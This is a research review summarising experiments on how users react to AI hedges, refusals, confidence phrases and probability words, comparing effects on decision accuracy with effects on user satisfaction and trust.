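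This may also explain why only first-person hedges reduced trust intention. People were more likely to blame the system itself for those hedges, which gave them a reason to doubt its other answers. If this is right, lower trust in the system caused both the loss of approval and most of the gain in accuracy. The estimates are rough, though, and Kim and colleagues did not test this comparison between the groups.

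People were right to trust this system less, since those without it got more questions right on average than any group that used it. They also took less time per question than those who saw confident answers (1.57 minutes against 2.13). Of those without AI, 92.9% searched the web, compared with 19.1% of those who saw confident answers. Kim and colleagues chose the system's high error rate to have enough examples of right and wrong answers with and without hedges.

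Their figures can be used to make a rough estimate for a more accurate assistant, assuming people still reacted to right and wrong answers in the same way. Compared with having no AI, confident answers raised accuracy by 10.6 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 points where it was wrong. A confident assistant would therefore raise accuracy overall if it was right more than about 75% of the time. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 14.8 points on the questions the AI got wrong and made little difference on the others. If only 5% of the AI's answers were wrong, hedging would add less than one correct answer per 100 questions. An assistant that still hedged half its answers could lose as much approval as before while improving accuracy much less.

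### Hedges on wrong answers only

An accurate assistant therefore has to hedge the specific claims it is unsure about. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this matters with a puzzle. A human sees a target pattern and tells an AI which piece to place where, and the AI chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces. If the human asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the AI may pick the wrong one and report that it has placed the pink piece.

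The researchers showed recordings of such exchanges to 210 UK residents, who judged the AI's moves from the human partner's point of view. Participants could accept a move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions, and 41 to 43 people saw each version.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
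|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped them reject wrong moves while still accepting almost as many right ones. The AI sounded about as confident as before (85.7 out of 100, compared with 85.5). An assistant can thus help people catch its mistakes without expressing doubt if it is specific enough for them to notice a mismatch.

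For the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct pieces to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%, which was still significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.014). Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. People given this version did about as well as those who could see the board.

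No real assistant could follow this policy, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues therefore tried one that a developer could use. They had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and hedged the moves for which the probability was spread widely across the pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so about 69% of the hedges were on wrong moves, barely more than the 64% expected from random placement.

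Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right moves that the model wrongly flagged. The drop is large, but 13 moves are too few for a reliable figure, and the researchers didn't test it for significance. Acceptance fell by about 18 points across all right moves (p = 0.09), and from 57% to 41% on the wrong moves that the model flagged (p = 0.22). Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly aimed hedges can do more harm than good, which is plausible but goes further than these results. There is firmer evidence that people were much worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with the model's own hedges than with the well-aimed ones.

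Newer models may not solve the problem. The researchers also tested two later OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and found that uncertainty measured in this way was only weakly related to errors in all three models (an AUC between 0.55 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance). Hedging whenever a model was more uncertain than usual would have flagged 57–68% of wrong moves, but also 41–48% of right ones.

One cause is that the models often made mistakes without becoming more uncertain. Vague instructions raised their uncertainty, as they should, but adding similar-looking pieces to the board caused many more errors with hardly any more uncertainty. The models often settled on the wrong piece instead of dividing their confidence among the lookalikes. Copilot may have made the same kind of mistake about spironolactone by confusing common use with official approval.

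### How aim decides whether hedging helps

An invented example makes it easier to see how the choice of which answers to hedge matters. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and hedges 20 of its answers. Users accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones when the answers are unhedged, and 50% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones when they are hedged. These rates roughly match those in the puzzle experiment.

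| Where the 20 hedges fall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 64.0 | 12.0 |
| All on wrong answers | 64.0 | 7.0 |
| Half on wrong answers, half on right ones | 61.0 | 9.5 |
| At random (4 on wrong answers, 16 on right ones) | 59.2 | 11.0 |

Hedges placed only on wrong answers prevent five mistakes without causing users to reject any right answers. Random hedges prevent one mistake but cause users to reject 4.8 right answers, so they are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is about five times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a drug dose but probably not of a film recommendation. When half the hedges are on wrong answers, users avoid 2.5 mistakes and reject three right answers, so hedging is worthwhile even if accepting a wrong answer is only slightly worse than rejecting a right one.

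Kim and colleagues' random hedges resembled the third row more than the fourth. Their AI was wrong half the time, so half of the hedges were attached to wrong answers by chance. When an assistant is usually right, random hedges will mostly discourage people from using good answers.

Users see the same number of hedges with all three kinds of hedging in the table. If each hedge irritates users equally, badly aimed hedges lose a developer as much approval as perfectly aimed ones, but help users much less. People might come to value hedges that prove useful, but Kim and colleagues did not vary how well the hedges were aimed, and Poelitz and colleagues focused on how people judged the moves rather than on whether they would use the AI again.

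### Moderate confidence

Unlike the experiments described so far, which compared hedged answers with unhedged ones, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) varied how much uncertainty an AI expressed. In their study, 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in words. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the AI was accurate.

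This is the most encouraging result for developers who want their assistants to hedge, since users both performed better and liked the assistant more. But the game may partly explain it. A clue in Codenames can fit several words, so a good player naturally says "It could be", and one who is always sure seems careless. Users may be less receptive to doubt about a documented fact, such as FDA approval. Xu and colleagues advise developers to put accuracy first, especially for hard tasks, but their summary of the project doesn't give the size of the effects, so the result is hard to compare with the drop in trust intention that Kim and colleagues found.

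A second experiment, reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), measured how far AI answers changed people's minds. 304 people in the United States judged factual claims and controversial opinions before and after reading an AI response, giving their belief as a percentage each time. If someone thought a claim 30% likely to be true and the AI supported it, a move to 45% counted as a shift of 15 points towards the AI's position. A move to 60% counted as a shift of 30 points and as a switch, because the person had changed sides.

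The researchers wrote versions of each response with different amounts of detail and three levels of confidence. The least confident versions contained hedges, such as "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro". The most confident used words like "undoubtedly", and the medium versions contained neither hedges nor such words.

Detailed responses in the medium tone changed beliefs most overall, although the researchers had expected the most confident wording to do so. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them change sides. Perhaps words like "undoubtedly" make people who already disagree more resistant.

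Wu and colleagues' result does not confirm the one from Codenames, although both favour a "medium" level. Their medium version was a plain answer with no expression of doubt, much like the confident answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues' result therefore gives developers a reason to leave out "undoubtedly" but not to add "I'm not sure".

In about 12% of cases in this experiment, people also moved away from the position they thought the AI had taken, more often when it sounded unsure. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so anyone who moved away from its answer because of a hedge ended up further from the truth. Kim and colleagues used an AI that deserved a lot of doubt, whereas Wu and colleagues used one that deserved none, at least about facts. The same wording can therefore improve decisions in one experiment and worsen them in another, even if people react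 to it the same way.

### Related experiments from 2026

Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to the same question, though none repeats Kim and colleagues' design. In the closest one, *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people factual questions with an AI's answer and its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant one ("I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question") or neither. In half of the trials, the researchers also put an error in the reasoning.

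| Last sentence of the reasoning | Accepted the answer | Trust in the answer (1–5) | Trust in the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 96% | 4.14 | 3.95 |
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 3.76 |
| Hesitant | 84% | 3.75 | 3.55 |

The hesitant sentence significantly lowered both kinds of trust compared with no sentence. Acceptance differed by 12 points between confident and hesitant sentences, and by eight points between sound and faulty reasoning (94% and 86%). People apparently responded at least as much to how sure the AI sounded as to whether its reasoning made sense.

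Yet some of the same participants praised expressions of uncertainty. One wrote that they "allowed me to see how much I could trust the AI". This is consistent with the ratings, because someone who values a warning may use it to trust an answer less. A developer could therefore get opposite results from asking users whether they want honest uncertainty and from looking at their ratings of individual answers.

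Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether people decided correctly. In their printed example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, even when its reasoning contains an error. Rejecting that answer because the AI sounded hesitant would be a mistake.

Participants also asked for reasoning in separate steps, so that they could find where it went wrong. A hesitant sentence at the end of an answer can't help them find the error. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a word, a logical step and a whole response. A hedge about the doubtful step would give users something specific to check. It might also do less damage to their opinion of the rest of the answer, just as impersonal hedges seem to have done less damage in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

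The effect of a risk warning may depend on what people want from the system. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared four kinds of risk message about health chatbots with a generic disclaimer, and measured how comfortable people were relying on a chatbot compared with a traditional search. Those who saw a risk message were generally less comfortable, though the size and significance of the difference varied between tasks. Comfort was lowest for medical questions, where it fell with all four messages. For emotional companionship, people preferred the chatbot whatever message they had seen, perhaps because a search engine offers little company. A developer may therefore lose more users by warning them about tasks for which they have a good alternative.

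In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged 40 factual claims with optional advice in eight styles. The experiment varied the style of the advice rather than its certainty. Direct answers and step-by-step explanations were associated with the largest gains in accuracy. However, participants most liked a style that offered plausible but tangential context. They least liked one that set out competing interpretations, largely because it took too long.

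Participants learned after every claim whether they had judged it correctly, which gave them a better chance than most chatbot users have to notice which advice worked. Their preferences still didn't follow accuracy. This is some evidence against the hope that users will favour the most useful adviser once they see results, although each style covered only five claims and Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory. The complaint about time suggests that a long explanation of uncertainty could lose approval even if users don't mind the uncertainty itself.

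### Decisions and approval compared

The table sets the effects on decisions beside those on approval.

| Study | Comparison | Effect on decisions | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedges with confident answers | Accuracy up 8.9 points | Trust intention down 0.34 out of 5; trust belief about the same |
| Kim and colleagues | Impersonal hedges with confident answers | Accuracy up 4.0 points (not significant) | Trust intention up 0.11 out of 5 (not significant) |
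| Poelitz and colleagues | Hedges on wrong moves only with no hedges | Acceptance of wrong moves down 21 points; right moves down 5 (not significant) | Not a main measure |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Hedges chosen by the model's uncertainty with no hedges | Acceptance of wrong moves down 7 points and right moves down 18 (neither significant) | Not a main measure |
| Xu and colleagues | Medium uncertainty with low or high | Better performance | Higher trust and satisfaction |
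| Wu and colleagues | Hedged, plain and very confident answers | Detailed, plain answers changed beliefs most | Not a main measure |
| Sun and colleagues | A hesitant sentence with none | Acceptance down 7 points; accuracy not measured | Trust in the system down 0.21 out of 5 |
| *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* | Risk messages with a generic disclaimer | Accuracy not measured | Generally less comfort relying on a chatbot instead of search |
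| Sabouri and colleagues | Eight styles of advice | Direct answers and step-by-step explanations helped most | People preferred tangential context |

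## How users rate an AI that declines to answer

An assistant that declines to answer gives the user even less to act on than one that hedges. To test how much approval this loses, Nahar and colleagues mixed refusals with correct and false answers in one session.

### Two or four refusals in 18 answers

The researchers recruited 599 people in the United States in February 2026. Each participant saw 18 questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it or what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, and an animation typed them out as if the AI were replying live. The researchers got false answers by telling the models to change important information in a correct answer while keeping the answer believable.

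Each of the five groups had about 120 people. One group saw nine correct answers, nine hallucinations and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals and two saw four, with the remaining answers split evenly between correct answers and hallucinations. Some refusals said only "I'm unable to answer that question." Others also explained that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

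The table shows average satisfaction on a five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues report the session averages of 3.38 and 3.21. The other three averages are calculated from their averages for each type of answer.

| Group | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Refusals | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
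| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

Users rated unexplained refusals close to 1, the lowest possible score. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, but users still rated them more than a point below hallucinations. When there were four refusals, explanations raised satisfaction by only 0.18 points, which could be due to chance.

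Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for an assistant that keeps failing to answer. Repetition may also have contributed, because people who saw two explained refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. Reasons specific to each question might have lost less of their effect.

Average satisfaction over the session was 0.16 points lower with two explained refusals than with none, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The groups were about equally satisfied with the correct answers, and also with the false ones, so the refusals account for the drop.

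The refusals in this experiment replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers, but a good assistant would decline mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. Suppose it declined, without explanation, four of the nine questions it would have got wrong, and people rated each type of answer as they did here. The share of its answers that were correct would rise from 50% to 64%, but average satisfaction would still fall from 3.38 to about 2.99, because people rated a false answer 1.7 points above a refusal.

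### Why hallucinations scored higher

Participants didn't know which answers were false, so these results don't show that people prefer falsehoods to an honest admission of ignorance. In the group without refusals, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.98 out of 5 and that of hallucinations at 3.06. They noticed a difference, but a rating of 3.06 suggests that they thought a typical hallucination might well be right, which is a good reason to prefer it to no answer. Their satisfaction was only slightly lower than their accuracy ratings for both kinds of answer.

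Nahar and colleagues suggest that people also value getting a definite answer for its own sake. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the ratings. Telling participants which answers were false and then asking them to rate the answers again would help distinguish the two explanations.

Participants also didn't have to make a decision based on the answers, and they earned the same whether or not they spotted the errors. A false answer about swallowing gum did them no harm, but one about a drug dose could do serious harm. People might rate a refusal more favorably if they could see the harm it had prevented.

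The choice of questions probably also lowered the ratings of refusals. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and all had known answers. An AI that says it can't find enough information on whether brown sugar is healthier than white sugar looks incompetent, because anyone can look it up. The same reply might seem sensible if the question were who will win an election in ten years.

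Other features of the experiment may have made refusals less annoying than they would be in ordinary use. Participants hadn't chosen the questions and had no particular need for the answers. They also couldn't rephrase a question after a refusal. For a real user, rephrasing might produce an answer or might only add to the frustration.

### Opinions of the system as a whole

After the last answer, participants rated the system on 12 qualities, such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. Nahar and colleagues averaged these 13 ratings into an overall evaluation, which did not differ significantly between the five groups. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. Refusals therefore probably didn't lower people's overall opinion of the system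 much, although a small loss is possible.

The paper cites a similar 2023 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people found a system that withheld its uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as one that always made a prediction. People can apparently dislike a refusal without thinking less of the system.

A developer would most like to know whether refusals make people less willing to use the system again. But the paper gives only the average intention to do so for all participants, 3.10 out of 5, not the average for each group. Since this was one of 13 ratings, the overall evaluation could stay much the same even if refusals made people somewhat less willing to return.

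Ratings also differed between people in a way the average doesn't show. Before the session, participants answered six questions about their need for cognitive closure, which is how much someone wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. One item was "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The table compares ratings of the system that never refused with average ratings of the four that did, for people at three levels of this trait.

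| Need for closure | Advantage of never refusing | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | −0.24 | No |
| Average | +0.09 | No |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | +0.41 | Yes |

People with a high need for closure didn't dislike individual refusals any more than others did, but they thought less of the system for refusing. They were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need for closure. If an assistant tried to please these users by always answering, it would give them more false answers, which they are less likely than others to notice.

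Refusing didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. The groups that saw refusals rated correct answers between 3.86 and 3.92 for accuracy, and the group that saw none rated them 3.98. Ratings of hallucinations were also similar in all the groups. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that users don't assume a system that sometimes declines is more careful when it does answer.

In this experiment, though, they would have been wrong to see it that way, because half of the AI's answers were false in every group, however often it refused. An assistant that abstains when it is likely to be wrong should be right more often when it does answer. Users might notice this if they found out which answers were right, but the experiment gave them no way to do so.

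### Can't answer and won't answer

People who are told "I'm unable to answer that question" also have to guess why the AI can't answer. The next table gives three reasons for declining, with an example of each. The first two examples come from *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), and the third combines the refusal and one of the explanations that Nahar and colleagues used.

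| Reason for declining | Example | What a user might gain by asking a different assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A policy forbids an answer | "I can't help with that because it may be harmful" | The answer, if the other assistant has looser rules |
| The system lacks a tool or data | "I can't answer because I lack real-time data" | The answer, if the other assistant has the tool or data |
| The system is too uncertain (abstention) | "I'm unable to answer that question, as I found conflicting information" | A better-informed answer, or only a more confident guess |

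A policy refusal can also feel like an accusation, because it implies that the user asked for something wrong. An assistant that says it doesn't know is admitting a limit of its own. Evidence that users hate policy refusals is therefore a poor guide to how they would rate an assistant that admits it doesn't know.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models, support the distinction. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. He trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to separate ethical refusals from those due to technical limits or lack of information. Ethical refusals won less often than both technical refusals and ordinary answers. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives the win rates as 8% for ethical refusals and 36% for ordinary answers. (Voters can also declare a tie, so ordinary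 answers can win less than half the time.)

These votes come from people using their own prompts, which is an advantage over a laboratory study. But voters usually saw the refusal next to another model's answer, which made the refusal look worse than it would alone. The prompts that lead to ethical refusals also differ from those that lead to technical ones, and Kireyev notes that the analysis doesn't adjust for such differences. They may therefore explain part of the gap between the two kinds of refusal.

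Even refusals in the technical category don't always express uncertainty, since an assistant without live data may be sure that it can't give today's share price. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat texts and counted any failure as a refusal. In the first round of data collection, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the text, a reason unrelated to ethics or uncertainty.

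### Softer ways to decline

The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) studied this with about 105 people. According to Nahar and colleagues, brief denials without a reason frustrated people more than informative ones and seemed less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 pairs of potentially harmful requests and AI replies. People preferred refusals with an explanation to flat ones, but liked full answers best. The most successful compromise was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out actionable details. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

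The way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's reason for asking accounted for 0.04%. People seem to judge whether a refusal was right largely by how they were treated.

An abstaining assistant lacks the details the user asked for, so it can't copy partial compliance exactly, but it can still suggest a next step, as doctors do. Zheng and colleagues tested requests that a model could answer but shouldn't, so their figures don't show how much suggesting a next step would improve an abstaining assistant's ratings.

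These studies all recorded ratings or votes, but Kireyev used chat logs to see whether people sent another message after a refusal. Because the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, Kireyev could compare users who asked for much the same thing. The analysis covered 15 models, many of them old, and produced 13 reasonably precise estimates for particular models and sets of conversations. In seven of these, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

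For one model, Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about three points once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get.

Continuing the conversation is also an uncertain sign of approval. In one set of conversations, 78% of the messages that people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The analysis included only prompts that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, so most of these refusals were probably due to policy rather than uncertainty. The analysis doesn't show how many users would leave after an honest "I don't know", and Xing's prediction that people would abandon ChatGPT if it often gave that answer remains untested.

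### When people stop saying "I don't know"

What an assistant says affects whether users recognise the limits of their own knowledge, so abstention may have a benefit that satisfaction ratings don't measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave the answer blank or say that they didn't know.

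Some participants could use an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mainly on text would have little information about them. Three newer models got most of the questions right, though all three failed on the hardest. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice, but they don't measure how often current assistants give it.

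In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat using recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%, respectively.

In later experiments, some participants had a reason to be careful because they earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the last two experiments, in which the researchers reminded these participants of the payments at every question.

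| How advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined: no AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. They were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

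In the second row, participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about three cents over six questions. With AI, participants got 16% right and 76% wrong and lost about 36 cents, so they would have done better to leave every answer blank.

The risk of losing money made people more careful. When advice came only on request, participants asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions if they could lose money, compared with 5.3 if they couldn't. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

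Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, and someone whose assistant is right about most things has a fair reason to trust it about a film. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If people do, much of the change would be harmless, since the AI would be filling real gaps in their knowledge.

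If the AI had abstained on the film questions, people would have had no false answer to copy from it. They might then have relied on their own memories, or admitted that they didn't know, as often as people without AI did. On questions with no money at stake, that could have raised the share of correct answers from about 9% to as much as 27%. Even an AI with no knowledge of the films could produce this gain, as long as it detected that it lacked that knowledge.

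None of the five experiments included an AI that declined to answer, so how users would respond is unknown. People might take the AI's "I don't know" as a sign that the question is too hard and give up on an answer they half remember. Outside the laboratory, they might also ask another assistant that will guess. Adding a group whose AI declined to answer would show which of these happens.

Such an experiment should also ask people to rate the AI, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not do. If people reacted as they did to Nahar and colleagues' refusals, they would be least satisfied with the AI that best protected them from mistakes. They might be more forgiving if they could lose money and learned the correct answers before rating it.

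## How people interpret probability words and confidence phrases from AI

An assistant that hedges instead of declining still gives the user an answer, but the user has to work out how much doubt the hedge expresses. Suppose an assistant uses "likely" for answers with a 70% chance of being correct, and 70% of them turn out to be correct. Its use of the word is perfectly calibrated, but it will still mislead a user who takes "likely" to mean 90%.

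### What "likely" means

People attach very different numbers to probability words. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which speakers and listeners used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews suggesting that each person is fairly consistent, though some studies dispute this. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, while another takes it to mean at least 75%.

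Some organisations have tried to set standard meanings for probability words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales used by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO.

| Organisation | "Likely" | Next stronger phrase |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |
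| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", more than 90% |

Official scales define some probability words differently. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% in US intelligence reports and less than 10% in IPCC reports, so an event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. Chatbots have no agreed scale, so users can't look up what a chatbot means by "very unlikely."

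Readers also tend to interpret phrases for very high or very low probabilities as less extreme than intended. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research by Budescu and colleagues in which people underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. An assistant that says a side effect is "very unlikely" may therefore worry users more than the risk warrants.

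These differences in interpretation make it less likely that users will come to favour calibrated assistants. If an assistant uses "likely" to mean 70%, and is right 70% of the time when it says so, a user who reads the word as 90% will think it overconfident, and one who reads it as 50% will think it too timid, even if both have tracked its record correctly.

### Printing numbers beside words

An obvious remedy is to tell readers what the words mean. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes how Budescu and colleagues tried this with sentences from IPCC reports. When readers had a link to a table of definitions, their interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions 27% of the time on average. When the numerical range appeared in brackets after the word, they matched 40% of the time. Readers with the link opened the table only about one time in eight.

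The IPCC's scale may have caused some of the confusion. "Likely" officially covers everything above 66%, but a reader could reasonably assume it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

Wintle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the US intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They showed 924 people, mostly from Australia, eight statements from intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

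Each answer's score was the overlap between the participant's range and the official one, as a percentage of the span they covered together. If a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges overlapped by 10 points out of a combined span of 19, for a score of 53%.

Scores averaged 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the range in brackets. Linking to a table, or showing the range when the reader hovered over the word, made much less difference.

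Even the 66% partly understates how well people understood the brackets, because someone who saw "very unlikely (5–20%)" and answered 10–15% would score only 33% without having misunderstood anything. The gain from brackets is still large, and it suggests that an assistant should put any number in the answer itself, since few users would look up its hedges on a help page. Numbers leave some ambiguity, though, because users also read confidence percentages in conflicting ways.

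### What a model knows and what users believe

A model could have a good estimate of its own accuracy and still fail to convey it to the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information is lost. They used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all of which are now old. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the four options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

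Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Each person did this for 40 questions. In the first experiment, which had 122 participants, the models explained their answers in their usual way.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People's estimates, based on the models' explanations, scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, so the explanations conveyed little about the models' confidence.

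People also overestimated how often the models were right. This is less worrying because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore have been too trusting. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

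In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each more certain phrase made people more confident in the answer, so they understood the order of the phrases. The answers also came in three lengths. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, while the longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

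Longer answers made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 for the longest answers and 0.57 for the shortest). Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people judged the explanations superficially, partly by length. An assistant that explains its doubts at length may therefore restore the confidence that its hedge was meant to lower.

The phrases in this experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if they reflected it, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the results, keeping only the ratings where the phrase and the confidence happened to match. For example, if a model had low confidence in an answer, they kept ratings from people who had seen "I am not sure" and dropped those from people who had seen "I am sure".

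With this selection, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. The evidence for better discrimination was strong for two models, with Bayes factors above 100, and moderate for PaLM 2, with one of about 6.5. (A Bayes factor of 100 means that the data are 100 times as probable if there is a difference as if there is none.)

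This is good evidence that people can use well-matched hedges, but nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose hedges were matched throughout. Over a whole session, people might learn to rely on such hedges more, or tire of them.

Matching the phrases didn't help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept the model's answer. They could tell from the hedges which answers to doubt, but didn't know enough to pick better ones. Hedging did improve decisions in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, perhaps partly because people could search the web. A user who can't check an answer gains little from knowing that it is doubtful, and the hedge may only irritate them.

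### The same people in two languages

Speakers of some languages habitually hedge more than others, so a phrase that signals doubt in one language may be ordinary politeness in another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom were also fluent in English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language.

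Participants saw each question followed by the start of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer itself. They chose whether to use the AI's answer or look the answer up later. Because they had only the phrase to judge, this design isolates its effect but leaves out everything else that users normally consider.

The table shows how often people relied on strongly worded replies, such as "I'm confident it is". The second row comes from a separate test where GPT-4o answered multiple-choice exam questions and was told to include a confidence phrase. The third row is the product of the first two, an estimate of how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong.

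| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The estimate combines exam questions with geography trivia, so the exact percentages mean little. It also covers only strongly worded answers and does not account for how often a model gives them.

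GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, in line with how speakers of each language talk. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were hedges, whereas in English 96% expressed moderate or strong certainty. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers, because they were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Their general attitude to AI can't explain the difference, since the same people answered in both languages. They had apparently learned that Japanese speakers often hedge without having much doubt.

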